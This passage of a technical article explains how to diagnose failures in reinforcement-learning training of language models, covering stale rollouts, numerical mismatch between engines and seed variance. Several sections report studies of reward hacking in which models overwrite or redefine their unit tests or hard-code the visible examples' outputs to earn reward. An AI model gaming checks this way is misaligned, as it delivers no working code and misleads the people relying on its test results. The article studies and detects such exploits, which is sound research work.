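on the side toward which the token has already moved. Suppose 90% of tokens have a log-ratio within 0.05 of zero and one token has a log-ratio of 0.10, which makes it about 11% more likely than when the old model sampled it. The factor is 0.2, so its upper limit drops from 1.2 to 1.04. If the token has a positive advantage, it gets no further push. If the advantage is negative, it keeps its full gradient, which moves it back towards its old probability.

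The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with weights sent every step or every 8 steps. The table gives each run's best accuracy, in percent, on the AIME 2024 competition.

| Method | Weights sent every step | Weights sent every 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25 | 30.17, then collapsed |
| GSPO | 32.25 | 31.46, then collapsed |
| GSPO with routing replay | 34.00 | 33.13 |
| GSPO with adaptive clipping | 34.17 | 32.71 |
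| GSPO with both | 35.83 | 34.79 |

The absence of a collapse is more convincing than the gap between 33.13 and 34.79. The competition has only 30 problems, and the researchers averaged 8 attempts at each, so the gap amounts to about 4 answers in 240. Routing replay, which addresses expert switching rather than old weights, helped about as much as adaptive clipping, so staleness was not the only cause of the mismatch in this system.

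### Discarding rollouts that have waited too long

Staleness can also build up after a rollout is finished. Li, Ling and colleagues divide it into two parts:

$$\text{staleness}=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{while generating}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{while waiting}}$$

Here $v_t$ is the version of the weights that generated token $t$, $c$ is the trainer's version when the rollout was complete, and $j$ is the trainer's version when it trains on the rollout. If version 100 generated half of a rollout, version 102 generated the rest, and the trainer uses the rollout at version 107, then with $c = 102$ the tokens gained an average of 1 update of staleness during generation and 5 while waiting.

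Waiting staleness grows when the system generates rollouts faster than it can train on them. Finished rollouts pile up in a pool, and every update makes them one version older. Pool-aware control discards some of them when the pool exceeds its target size. With 100 rollouts in the pool and a target of 80, the discard rate is 20% before smoothing over time.

Rejecting the oldest rollouts could make training drift towards easy problems, because long rollouts become more stale during generation and often come from harder problems. The logged reward could also rise without any learning if it covered only the rollouts that the trainer kept. The method therefore counts waiting time in full towards staleness, but discounts generation time when the newer weights give the text written so far about the same probabilities as the old ones.

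The researchers tested it on math problems, using DAPO as the base recipe. The table gives average percent accuracy over six sets of competition problems at the best evaluation in 300 steps.

| Model and task | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Asynchronous with pool-aware control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 41.07 | 36.34 | 41.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, with code execution | 45.06 | 29.24 | 47.91 |

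Pool-aware control took 28 seconds per step, so it kept nearly all the speed of asynchronous training. The unfiltered asynchronous run with code execution finished 16 points below the synchronous one. Stale data can therefore make a run's final score much lower without causing an obvious break in its curve.

### Why a remedy for staleness can fail against rounding error

Old weights and numerical mismatch both make the sampling engine's probabilities differ from the training engine's, but Marek and Ryabinin found that the same correction can work for one and fail for the other. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In one set of runs, the sampling engine received new weights only every 64 steps. In another, its weights were up to date but it computed in a coarse 8-bit format. Training with the clipping rules of PPO (Schulman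 and colleagues) and DAPO did not collapse with the stale weights, but it did with the 8-bit engine. It also collapsed when the researchers added a fixed random offset to the sampling engine's weights.

Their explanation starts from the average update at one point in a text. Let $u$ be the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability, which statisticians call the score (it has nothing to do with the verifier's score), and let $A$ be the advantage:

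$$\mathbb E_{\text{samp}}[A\,u]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{samp}}[A]\;\mathbb E_{\text{samp}}[u]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{samp}}(A,u)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Only the second term depends on which tokens led to success. The first term vanishes when the engines agree, because the average of $u$ is then zero, but not when they disagree. Take again two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 each in the training engine, and 0.55 and 0.45 in the sampling engine. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of the first token is +0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second, so its average over sampled tokens is 0.275 − 0.225 = 0.05. If every rollout has an advantage of 1, there is nothing to learn, but training still makes the first token more likely.

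Drift pulls the training engine towards the sampling engine's probabilities at points where the expected advantage is positive, and pushes it away where the expected advantage is negative. The pull would eventually stop if the sampling engine's probabilities were fixed, but the sampling engine is a distorted copy of the model in training, so each step changes them too. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't remove the drift, because it makes the expected advantage average to zero over the group, but not at each point in the text. The expected advantage tends to be positive on the way to a correct answer and negative after a mistake.

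Score centering removes the drift by subtracting the average gradient under the sampling engine's distribution:

$$\tilde u=u-\mathbb E_{\text{samp}}[u]$$

The trainer needs the sampling engine's probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position, and approximates the rest. This added less than 1% to the running time. With the 8-bit engine, score centering worked as well alone as with importance sampling. With stale weights, the combination worked better, because score centering alone still measures the signal on text that the current model might no longer write.

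The researchers deliberately made the mismatch severe to get results within a few hundred steps. In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, uncorrected training remained stable when the inference engine used 8-bit arithmetic. When they also stored the engine's cache of earlier text in a 4-bit format, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while training with score centering or truncated importance sampling stayed stable.

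Li, Zhou and Lan repeated the comparison with three runs per setting. Their model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training and 46.5% after 40 steps on fresh, matching rollouts. The table gives its accuracy after 40 steps under each kind of mismatch.

| Correction | 8-bit sampling engine | Sampling engine with its original weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO clipping | 26.2 | 0.0 |
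| Importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Importance sampling with score centering | 46.0 | 32.0 |

PPO clipping failed under staleness in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, although it had not in the earlier ones by Li, Zhou and Lan. Li, Zhou and Lan computed the denominator of the policy ratio with the current model just before each batch, which hides staleness. Marek and Ryabinin instead used the probabilities logged by the sampling engine. They think this explains the different results, but they tested PPO only with their own method.

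They also split each token's mismatch into the model's movement since sampling and the numerical gap $\delta_t$ between engines. Measuring both takes one extra pass of the training engine with the sampling weights. The numerical gap stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training with the 8-bit engine, while the movement term grew roughly 100-fold in 40 steps with stale weights.

A fixed correction can therefore compensate for a numerical gap, but staleness grows beyond what it can correct unless the sampling engine gets new weights. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size of the importance weights fell below half at step 11. From then on, the run with importance sampling moved away from the model that fresh rollouts would have produced, and by step 30 the distance was 152 times the usual difference between two independent runs. The study's own method prevented the collapse by clipping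 the movement term, centring the numerical one and copying new weights to the sampling engine whenever the effective sample size dropped below half.

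## Random seeds: 325 runs and the timing of reward hacking

Two runs with the same settings can produce different curves even if nothing is wrong with either. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the order of the problems and the tokens sampled. Even repeating a seed may not reproduce a run exactly, because of rounding differences. Chance makes the reward jump from batch to batch, and it also shifts the step at which larger changes happen, such as the spread of an exploit.

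### How far one batch can jump

Suppose each step uses 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, the batch size in *Steering RL Training*, and the model passes half its rollouts on average. If the 256 rollouts were independent, the standard error of the batch reward would be $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/256}$, or about 0.03.

Rollouts for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, though, so the real error is larger. Let $m$ be the mean pass rate and $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation of the pass rate between prompts. For $P$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each, the variance of the batch reward is

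$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R)=\frac{1}{P}\left[\sigma_p^2+\frac{m(1-m)-\sigma_p^2}{G}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the random choice of prompts in the batch. The second comes from random variation within each prompt. A prompt with pass rate $p$ contributes $p(1-p)/G$, and the average of $p(1-p)$ over prompts is $m(1-m)-\sigma_p^2$.

If $\sigma_p=0.35$, the spread is wide, and the model nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others. The first term is then 0.1225 and the second is 0.1275/16, or 0.008. Their sum divided by 16 is 0.0082, so the standard error is about 0.09, three times that of the same number of independent rollouts. The batch gives as precise an estimate as 31 independent rollouts.

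| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Total rollouts | Standard error | Typical change between two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.090 | 0.13 |
| 16 × 64 | 1,024 | 0.088 | 0.12 |
| 64 × 4 | 256 | 0.049 | 0.07 |
| 64 × 8 | 512 | 0.047 | 0.07 |
| 256 × 1 | 256 | 0.031 | 0.04 |

Quadrupling the rollouts per prompt hardly reduces the noise, while spreading the same 256 rollouts over 64 prompts nearly halves it.

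The last column is the standard deviation of the difference between two steps when the model has not changed. With 16 prompts, a change of 13 points from one step to the next is ordinary, and a change below about 25 points is not by itself evidence that the model changed. A run of 200 steps would contain about ten changes larger than that even if the model learned nothing. With 64 prompts and 8 rollouts each, a 25-point jump is nearly four standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be chance.

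Noise of this kind does not last, so averaging over steps helps. An average over ten steps has a standard error of about 0.03, so a lasting shift of 10 points stands out. Averaging also makes it harder to tell when the shift began. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used 16 prompts with 8 rollouts each and smoothed its training curves with a trailing average over 15 steps. On such a plot, a jump that happens in a single step looks like a ramp 15 steps long.

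An engineer can also compare two runs that use the same prompts at the same step. If the same prompts are hard for both models, the first term cancels, and the standard error of the difference is only about 0.03.

### 325 runs with two planted flaws

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how much the timing of reward hacking varies. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems using GRPO. Their 325 runs covered 33 settings and used more than 19 million rollouts and about 9,000 GPU hours.

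In 305 of the runs, the model could overwrite its tests, as in *Steering RL Training*, with the same number of problems and the same reward scale. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for minimal code, and the verifier gave full reward to code that passed only those examples. One answer to a problem about colouring a grid returned the expected output for each of three inputs and 0 for everything else.

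The researchers recorded exploit onset, the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts use the exploit. If a run never reached onset, they recorded its last step. Their labels are stricter than those in *Steering RL Training*. An answer that solves the problem but also redefines the tests counts as an exploit if the redefined tests would accept a placeholder that always returns 0, reject the reference solution or check less than the original tests. The same run can therefore reach onset earlier under the stricter labels.

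Batch noise also affects the measured onset, because onset is the first crossing of a threshold. Suppose the exploit's share varies between prompts as much as the pass rate in the example above, and its true value stays at 0.41 for a while. About one batch in six would then show a share of 0.5 or more, and the chance of at least one such batch in ten steps is above 80%. The measured onset will therefore usually be too early in a run whose true share stays just below half for a while.

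### What moved the onset

The researchers found that models that exploited the flaw more often before training did not reliably reach onset sooner. One model with a higher initial exploit rate took substantially longer than another with a lower rate, and models that hardly ever used the exploit at first could still find and amplify it quickly.

The runs with visible example tests suggest why. Early in training, most answers that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions. Clearly hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually took over. The initial rate of a behaviour doesn't measure how readily it spreads from one problem to others once learned.

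Repeated runs of the same recipe also reached onset at different steps, although a recipe fixes the order of the problems. A plausible reason is that exploits are rare early in training, so their number varies by chance. At the initial rate of 0.09% of answers in *Steering RL Training*, a model would produce about 4.6 exploits in the first 20 steps with 256 rollouts per step. By chance, about one run in six would produce two or fewer, and a similar share would produce seven or more. As the exploit spreads, an early difference of a few rollouts can grow into a difference of many steps in onset.

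The recipe itself moved the onset in several ways. More rollouts per prompt brought it forward. The researchers point out that a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. GRPO's normalisation makes the effect weaker than proportional. If a fraction $q$ of rollouts use the exploit, $q$ is small and every other rollout fails, a group contains one exploit with probability of about $Gq$. The earlier calculation gives the push from such a group as $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the average push is

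$$Gq\cdot\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}=q\sqrt{G-1}$$

Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt therefore doubles the initial push but quadruples the rollouts in each step. If reward hacking started in half as many steps, it would still start after twice as many rollouts, so "earlier" here refers only to training steps.

Reward hacking also began earlier when the model saw the easiest problems first than it did with many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few rollouts succeed honestly and the exploit has little competition. This agrees with Wu and Tang's experiments, in which the exploit took over sooner when honest reward was scarce.

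*SimHack* reports that the learning rate changes the timing of the exploit but does not state the direction. One result suggests that a lower rate delays it, possibly beyond the end of training. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the default of 7 × 10⁻⁵, every forecast of the median onset was exactly right, whether it came from a simulation or from real runs. The most likely explanation is that no run reached onset and each had its final step recorded as the onset. A lower rate also delayed the collapses caused by stale samples, so a later onset at a lower rate does not favor either cause.

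### Predicting the onset without running it

The researchers also built a simulator, which ignores the model's weights and tracks only behaviour. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an answer is correct, uses the exploit or does neither. Each simulated step picks the problems that the recipe prescribes, draws random answers from those probabilities and scores them as GRPO would. It then updates the probabilities for all problems, using

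$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta_tA_t)\odot\Delta_t+\eta_t b_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is how much the log-odds of a correct answer and of an exploit, each relative to "neither", have changed since the start of training. The learning-rate schedule sets $\eta_t$, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The sampled answers determine $A_t$, which strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and $b_t$, which adds new ones. Through these terms, an exploit that earns reward on one problem can raise the odds of an exploit on another. The full version also smooths the updates over time.

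The simulator has to learn from real runs how strongly the problems influence each other. For the main test, the researchers fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with one recipe, which took about 133 GPU hours. They then gave it the 4-billion-parameter model's initial behaviour and simulated 100 runs for each of eight recipes. One real run of the larger model took about 49 GPU hours.

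To judge the forecasts, they also trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. They split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five, used the median onset of one group to predict the other's, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average relative error of each method.

| Recipe | Five real runs | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random order 1 | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| Random order 2 | 27.9% | 13.8% |
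| Problems with the most initial exploits first | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Problems with the most initial exploits last | 44.5% | 18.1% |
| Easiest problems first | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 40.3% | 19.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

The simulator can predict real runs better than other real runs of the same recipe because it takes its median over 100 runs, while a median of only five runs is noisy. Both methods also predict a noisy target. If onset times followed a normal distribution, even a perfect forecast of the true median would miss the median of five new runs by about 17% on average. The simulator's error of 11.3% is below that, so some of its lead is probably luck with these particular runs.

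The simulator's lead over the five real runs was also much smaller for early onsets. The researchers scored forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs had reached onset, and penalized forecasts more for being too late than too early. The average loss was 7.9% for the simulator and 8.3% for the five real runs.

The simulator was more useful for comparing recipes. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used it to choose four problem orders that they had designed by hand to delay the exploit, then tested them in real training runs. The exploit began 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, and the model was slightly better at solving problems honestly just before it began. The simulator can't diagnose a run with an unknown flaw, however, because it needs earlier runs on the same problems with the exploits already labelled.

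### What one run can show about a cause

The errors of the five-run forecasts directly measure the effect of chance, because both groups of five used the same recipe. Excluding the recipe that apparently never reached onset, the average error is 27%. Assuming a normal distribution, this implies a standard deviation between single runs of about 45% of the typical onset. The figure is rough and ranges from about 15% with the easiest problems first to over 70% with the most exploit-prone problems last. The three seeds in *Steering RL Training*, where the exploit always took over between steps 80 and 100, may have understated the spread.

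Suppose the jump usually comes at step 100, with a standard deviation of 45 steps. In two runs of an unchanged recipe, the jumps will then be 40 or more steps apart about half the time. So an engineer who sees a jump at step 80, changes the number format in the sampling engine, and sees the jump at step 120 in the next run can't conclude from these two runs that the format mattered.

An 80% chance of detecting a 50% delay at the usual 5% significance level would require about 13 runs with each setting. At the compute per run used in *SimHack*, that comes to nearly 1,300 GPU hours for a 4-billion-parameter model. A change that doubles the time to onset, as the chosen problem orders did, would need four or five runs with each setting, or more if the spread grows with the delay.

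### Final accuracy varies much less

In several 2026 papers, ordinary GRPO training runs with three seeds reached very similar final scores. The verifier in all of these papers checked answers to math problems.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps, with 128 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran GRPO repeatedly on two models as the baseline for a method that shortens answers. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) sampled up to 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems. Its score is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, averaged over values of $k$ up to 64 or 256.

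| Study and model | Measure | Results with three seeds | Standard deviation relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | Accuracy over six benchmarks | 50.22, 50.16, 49.50 | 0.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy over five benchmarks | 68.7 ± 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy over five benchmarks | 43.0 ± 0.7 | 1.6% |
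| Cao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME score, up to 64 answers | 30.31, 30.62, 30.37 | 0.5% |
| Cao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME score, up to 256 answers | 37.58, 39.89, 38.03 | 3.2% |

Exploit onset varied more than ten times as much as any of these. Averaging hides some variation. On AIME 2024 alone, Shan and colleagues' three seeds scored between 24.17% and 26.46%, a gap of 11 answers in 480. Chen and colleagues also found that average response length varied by about 12% between seeds, although accuracy hardly changed.

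Part of the contrast comes from what each number measures. A final score averages thousands of answers, often after the curve has flattened, when a run that learned slightly later has caught up. An onset is a single training step on the steepest part of a curve. If an exploit's share rises from 10% to 90% within 20 steps, two runs with onsets 30 steps apart will differ by about 80 points in between and hardly at all at the end.

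Even the small spread in final scores matters when two methods are close. Cao and colleagues compared GRPO with their variant of it, which gives more credit to rare kinds of correct solution. With up to 256 answers, the variant's gains for the three seeds were 1.90, 2.86 and 0.63 points, and the largest came from the seed used in their main comparison. The three GRPO runs differed from each other by as much as 2.3 points, which is more than the average gain.

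Other studies use only one seed. Yeo and colleagues report a gain of 6.5 points over GRPO from giving different tokens different amounts of credit, which is large compared with the other results in the table. But they used batches an eighth the size of Shan and colleagues' and a learning rate ten times as high, so their runs may vary more.

### Whether variable timing is itself evidence

The collapses from stale samples came at nearly the same step with each of three seeds, while exploit onsets in *SimHack* varied widely. One might therefore repeat a run with a few seeds and suspect an exploit if the onset step varies. A plausible explanation for the difference is that an exploit usually begins only after a rare rollout, whereas a collapse driven by steady movement of the weights should come after a predictable number of updates.

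The evidence already contains exceptions in both directions. The exploit came at fairly consistent times in the recipe that put the easiest problems first, and reward hacking followed the same pattern with all five seeds in Wu and Tang's experiments. Damage from numerical problems can also vary between seeds, as it did after Yu and colleagues added a badly chosen correction for engine mismatch.

Three seeds are too few to measure a spread. Suppose the true standard deviation is 45% for exploit onsets and 10% for collapse times. With three runs of each, a standard one-sided test for a difference in spread, at the 5% level, would detect the difference only about half the time. With five runs of each, it would do so about 85% of the time. If the standard deviation for exploit onsets were only 15%, as when the easiest problems come first, the test would detect the difference about one time in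 six with five runs of each.

Even a precise measurement of how much the onset varies between seeds would not distinguish an exploit from a legitimate skill that the model learned late. Such a skill can also start from a rare rollout, so its onset should vary between seeds too.

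## How to tell the causes apart

An engineer can rarely tell from the reward curve alone why it bent, and has to compare it with other signals and then run tests. The table compares eight signals across five possible causes. "Numerical mismatch" covers differences between engines, number formats and expert routing. A dash means there is little evidence either way.

| Signal | Exploit | Numerical mismatch | Learning rate too high | Stale samples | Chance |
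|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of reward | Steeply up, then flat | Down, sometimes with a partial recovery; flat in a stalled run | Up, then an abrupt fall | Up, then an abrupt fall | Up or down for a step or two |
| Independent re-grading | Far below the verifier's reward | Should agree with the verifier | Should agree | Should agree | Should agree |
| Gradient norm | — | Late spike, or none | Gradual rise | — | Isolated spikes |
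| KL between old and current model | — | Normal for 700 steps, or rising | — | Grows as the weights move | — |
| Largest token mismatch | No reason to change | Log-probability gap near 1, in one case 3 | Gap per answer widens around the collapse | Small if both engines hold the same weights | No reason to change |
| Response length | Longer or shorter, depending on the flaw | — | Triples about 200 steps before the collapse | — | Differs by about 12% between seeds |
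| Entropy | — | Normal at first, then a surge or a fall | Lower than after a cut in the rate | — | — |
| Timing across seeds | Usually varies widely | Same pattern with three seeds | — | Within about 10% | Different every time |

This agreement is only an expectation. Studies of those causes mostly used math problems with known answers and tracked held-out accuracy, so there was little reason to re-grade stored rollouts.

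### Exceptions to every row

Reward can rise without an exploit. One run with mismatched engines regained part of its lost reward after step 650, and in *Beyond Precision* a run's reward surged near step 1,500 when only the learning rate was different. Reward can also fall because someone fixed the verifier. Re-grading misses an exploit when the second grader shares the first one's flaw, as happened when GPT-4o accepted neatly formatted wrong answers to held-out questions.

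The gradient norm and the KL divergence can both change too late to warn of a decline in reward. In the run with recomputed probabilities in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the reward fell by more than half while the KL looked normal, and the gradient norm spiked only after the decline had begun. Gradient norm spikes also occur by the thousands in supervised runs that finish normally.

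A large token mismatch can be fairly harmless, since three mixture-of-experts models improved on grade-school math without any correction. Training can also have problems without a mismatch, since BF16 slowed learning even when the two engines matched bit for bit.

In the *Beyond Precision* runs, answers tripled in length while accuracy was still rising, and nobody reported an exploit. Entropy fell in some of Dong and colleagues' failing runs and rose in others. When the model saw the easiest problems first, exploits began at similar times across seeds.

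### Reading and re-grading stored rollouts

The simplest test is to read rollouts that the run has already saved. WalkingLabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide*, an appendix to an online course, recommends reading high-reward rollouts, low-reward rollouts and a random selection from the latest checkpoint. A small sample is enough to find an exploit that has become common. If 10% of the rewarded rollouts use it, a random sample of 50 of them has a 0.5% chance of missing it entirely. If only 1% use it, that chance is 61%, so reading is a poor way to catch an exploit early.

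The engineer then scores rollouts from before and after the event with a second grader that the model can't influence. This gives the solved share $s$ directly, and the exploited share $e$ is the mean reward minus $s$. There are three main outcomes:

- The reward rose and $s$ did not. The model is exploiting the verifier, because a numerical fault changes what the model writes but doesn't make two graders disagree about it.
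- The reward and $s$ rose together. This rules out any exploit that the second grader can detect, and leaves real learning, a recovery from an earlier decline, or chance.
- The reward and $s$ fell together. This rules out a repaired verifier as the cause, and an instability becomes the main suspect.

Re-grading can undercount an exploit, because some answers tamper with the tests and also solve the problem. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a study of how to use a strong verifier to check a weak one, measured this on 353 held-out LeetCode problems with 16 answers each. In one group of trained models, 90% to 99% of answers defined their own tests, on easy and hard problems alike. The share that defined their own tests and also failed the task was 30 percentage points higher on the hardest third than on the easiest third. An engineer who re-graded only easy problems could conclude that the exploit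 was rare when nearly every answer contained it. It helps to count the behaviour as well, for example by searching for answers that define the test function.

Re-grading can also make ordinary mistakes look like exploits. In the *SimHack* runs of Deng and colleagues, many early answers that passed only the visible examples were simply wrong. Only reading the code can distinguish these from hard-coded answers.

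### Checking which problems were in the batch

You can also use the logs to check whether a jump came from the choice of problems. Suppose the model passes 35% of attempts on average, but 57% on one batch of 16 prompts. If it had passed 55% of its earlier attempts at those same prompts, the batch was easy, and that explains the jump. If it had passed 35%, the jump came from something other than the choice of prompts.

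The same logs show whether the reported reward covers all rollouts or only the groups the trainer kept. Von Csefalvay suggests comparing the rewards of rollouts that hit the length limit with those of rollouts that ended naturally, because a truncated program may not run and then gets no reward. If the share of truncated rollouts rises, reward on a coding task can fall even if the model has not lost any ability.

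WalkingLabs adds that each rollout should be labeled with the version of the model that wrote it. Without that label, an engineer can't tell whether a drop in reward coincided with a batch of unusually old rollouts.

This test rules out an accident of sampling. It can't distinguish an exploit from an instability, because both persist when the problems are typical.

### Scoring one checkpoint in both engines

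The next test takes a few GPU minutes. The sampling engine generates a few hundred answers from one checkpoint and saves each token's probability. The training engine then computes the probabilities of the same tokens with the same weights.

When the sampling and training engines use the same weights, any gap between their probabilities is numerical, because the model has not changed. Yu and colleagues track changes in the model separately, as an update ratio. To measure these changes, and so the effect of staleness, the engineer can score stored rollouts in the training engine with both the old and the current weights.

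The average gap is a poor summary, so the engineer should also look at the largest gap at any token, the total per answer and the share of tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of 2. The checkpoint should come from before the event, because a large gap in a collapsed model may be a result of the failure. In Ma and colleagues' experiments with expert routing, that last share passed 10% only after the collapse.

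A small gap on all of these measures makes engine mismatch an unlikely cause at that checkpoint. It doesn't rule out updates lost to BF16 rounding, which leave no gap between the engines. A large gap shows that the mismatch exists, but not that it caused the event. If the curve is flat, the one-token task from the Hugging Face experiments is a good next test.

### Forking the run before the event

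Forking the run is the most informative test, but it also takes the most compute. The engineer restarts training several times from a checkpoint saved before the event and changes one thing in each restart. The checkpoint needs to include the optimiser's state and the position in the data as well as the weights. Adam uses running averages of past gradients, and without them it would take different steps from the original run.

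The table gives two hypothetical forks, with all numbers invented. In run A the reward had jumped from 0.35 to 0.60, and in run B it had fallen from 0.35 to 0.12. Each arm starts 50 steps before the jump or fall and runs for 150 steps, and each figure is the average of three seeds.

| Arm | Run A: reward | Run A: solved | Run B: reward | Run B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
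| Exact engine | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Fresh samples | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Learning rate halved | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Loophole closed | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In run A, the jump still occurs with an exact engine or fresh samples. It disappears when the loophole is closed, and the solved share is then 13 points higher, so the jump came from the exploit. In run B, only the exact engine and the lower learning rate prevent the fall. The exact engine's success suggests numerical mismatch, and the fall with fresh samples makes staleness unlikely. The lower learning rate appears to work in both runs, although the causes differ.

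The experiment needs an arm with nothing changed, because if the event doesn't recur there, the engineer can't conclude that the changes in the other arms prevented it. Each arm also needs several seeds, because the arms can differ by chance. If the event occurs with all three seeds in the unchanged arm and none of the three in another arm, the probability of that split arising by chance is 1 in 20. With two seeds per arm, it is 1 in 6.

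Some of these changes are difficult to make cleanly:

**Exact engine.** Bit-for-bit agreement is slow, and few systems support it. A team without an exact engine can instead cap token weights and reject badly mismatched rollouts. This combination tracked the exact engine closely in the VeXact experiments. But a badly chosen correction can itself cause a collapse, so a bad result in this arm is hard to interpret.

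Sending new weights to the sampling engine after every update removes the bias from infrequent synchronisation but not other causes of failure, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*.

**Closed loophole.** To close the loophole, the engineer has to know the flaw or replace the verifier with a stronger one. Even then, the exploit's code may persist. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a strong verifier checked every answer that passed the weak one, and the reward depended on its result. The share of answers that used the exploit and failed the task still ranged from 1.4% to 21.1% across three seeds, and the share that defined their own tests ranged from 1.8% to 43.0%. A different reward rule for the checked answers cut the first share to zero and the second to at most 0.12%. The solved share is therefore a better measure of this arm than the presence of suspicious code.

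The result also depends on which checkpoint the test starts from. In *Beyond Precision*, halving the learning rate 50 steps before the usual collapse only delayed it, and Dong and colleagues found that returning to an earlier checkpoint did not prevent collapse in their runs. If every arm ends in the same event, the weights may already have been damaged at the starting checkpoint, and the engineer has to repeat the test from an earlier one.

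Five arms with three seeds each make 15 runs. A full run of the 4-billion-parameter model in *SimHack* took about 49 GPU hours, so 15 runs of half that length would take about 370 GPU hours. An engineer can avoid most of this computation by running only the unchanged arm and the one suggested by the tests that need less compute.

### Why a lower learning rate separates the causes poorly

Lowering the learning rate is the easiest change to make, and it often makes the event go away. But it delays both exploits and collapses, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

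The earlier model of a spreading exploit shows why. Let $q$ be the exploit's share of rollouts, $G$ the group size and $\eta$ the learning rate. While the exploit is rare, the average push towards it is $q\sqrt{G-1}$. If each update shifts the exploit's log-odds by $\kappa\eta$ times that push, with $\kappa$ a constant, the share grows by about $\kappa\eta\sqrt{G-1}\,q^2$ per step. Starting from a small share $q_0$, the exploit therefore takes off after roughly

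$$t_{\text{exploit}}\approx\frac{1}{\kappa\,\eta\,\sqrt{G-1}\;q_0}$$

steps. The collapses from stale samples followed $t_{\text{collapse}}=c/\eta$, with a constant $c$ that depended on the model and setup. Both times are inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate should roughly double both. The exploit formula assumes plain gradient steps and a lone exploit competing with failures, so the real relation will be less exact.

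If a jump came at step 90 and a collapse at step 300, a run at half the learning rate would reach them at about steps 180 and 600. An engineer who stopped the new run at step 150 would see neither and might conclude that the original learning rate had caused both.

Running the arm for longer helps a little. In the Llama experiments with stale samples, runs at a rate just below the stability boundary survived for more than twice the predicted collapse time, which they would not have done if the collapse had only been postponed. But an exploit can also fail to appear within a reasonable run, as probably happened in *SimHack* at less than half the usual rate. So even a long run without the event doesn't identify the cause.

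Lowering the learning rate can also create a new problem. BF16 rounding may discard the smaller updates, so the curve goes flat and the engineer believes the original problem is solved.

Lowering the learning rate is still useful as a treatment. A team that only needs the run to finish may not care which mechanism it has slowed down, as long as it re-grades the rollouts to check that an exploit isn't developing.

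### What guides and documentation advise

WalkingLabs advises checking the environment and data first, then the evaluation protocol, then the reward, and finally the optimiser. It warns against changing hyperparameters first, because each change adds a new variable. The experiments support this order, since the checks on data and reward take the least effort and are the most decisive.

WalkingLabs' advice on a collapse is harder to reconcile with that warning. When reward drops, KL spikes and the trainer keeps clipping many tokens, it recommends returning to a healthy checkpoint, lowering the learning rate, making fewer updates per batch and stopping updates when the KL gets too high. These steps may rescue the run, but anyone who takes them all at once won't learn which one worked.

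WalkingLabs also states that a policy collapse usually appears in the KL, the share of clipped tokens and the entropy before it affects reward. This holds for some runs, such as the search agents whose entropy rose sharply before they collapsed. It does not hold for the run with recomputed probabilities, or for Dong and colleagues' runs, where entropy still looked normal while the engine mismatch grew. Monitoring only these three quantities would miss both cases.

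WalkingLabs suggests using BF16 when FP16 overflows. That is reasonable for a very large model, where Nazemi and colleagues saw frequent FP16 overflows. But changing the format in only one engine can stall the run, as mismatched formats did on the one-token task.

Von Csefalvay's rules of thumb for GRPO run into trouble in several places:

| His advice | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A strong trend in response length almost always indicates reward hacking | Answers tripled in length in *Beyond Precision* while accuracy rose, with no exploit reported |
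| Clipping 10% to 30% of tokens is usually healthy, and under 1% suggests that updates are too cautious | The stalled Hugging Face run clipped 13.5% of tokens at step 3, and the run that learned clipped 1.0% |
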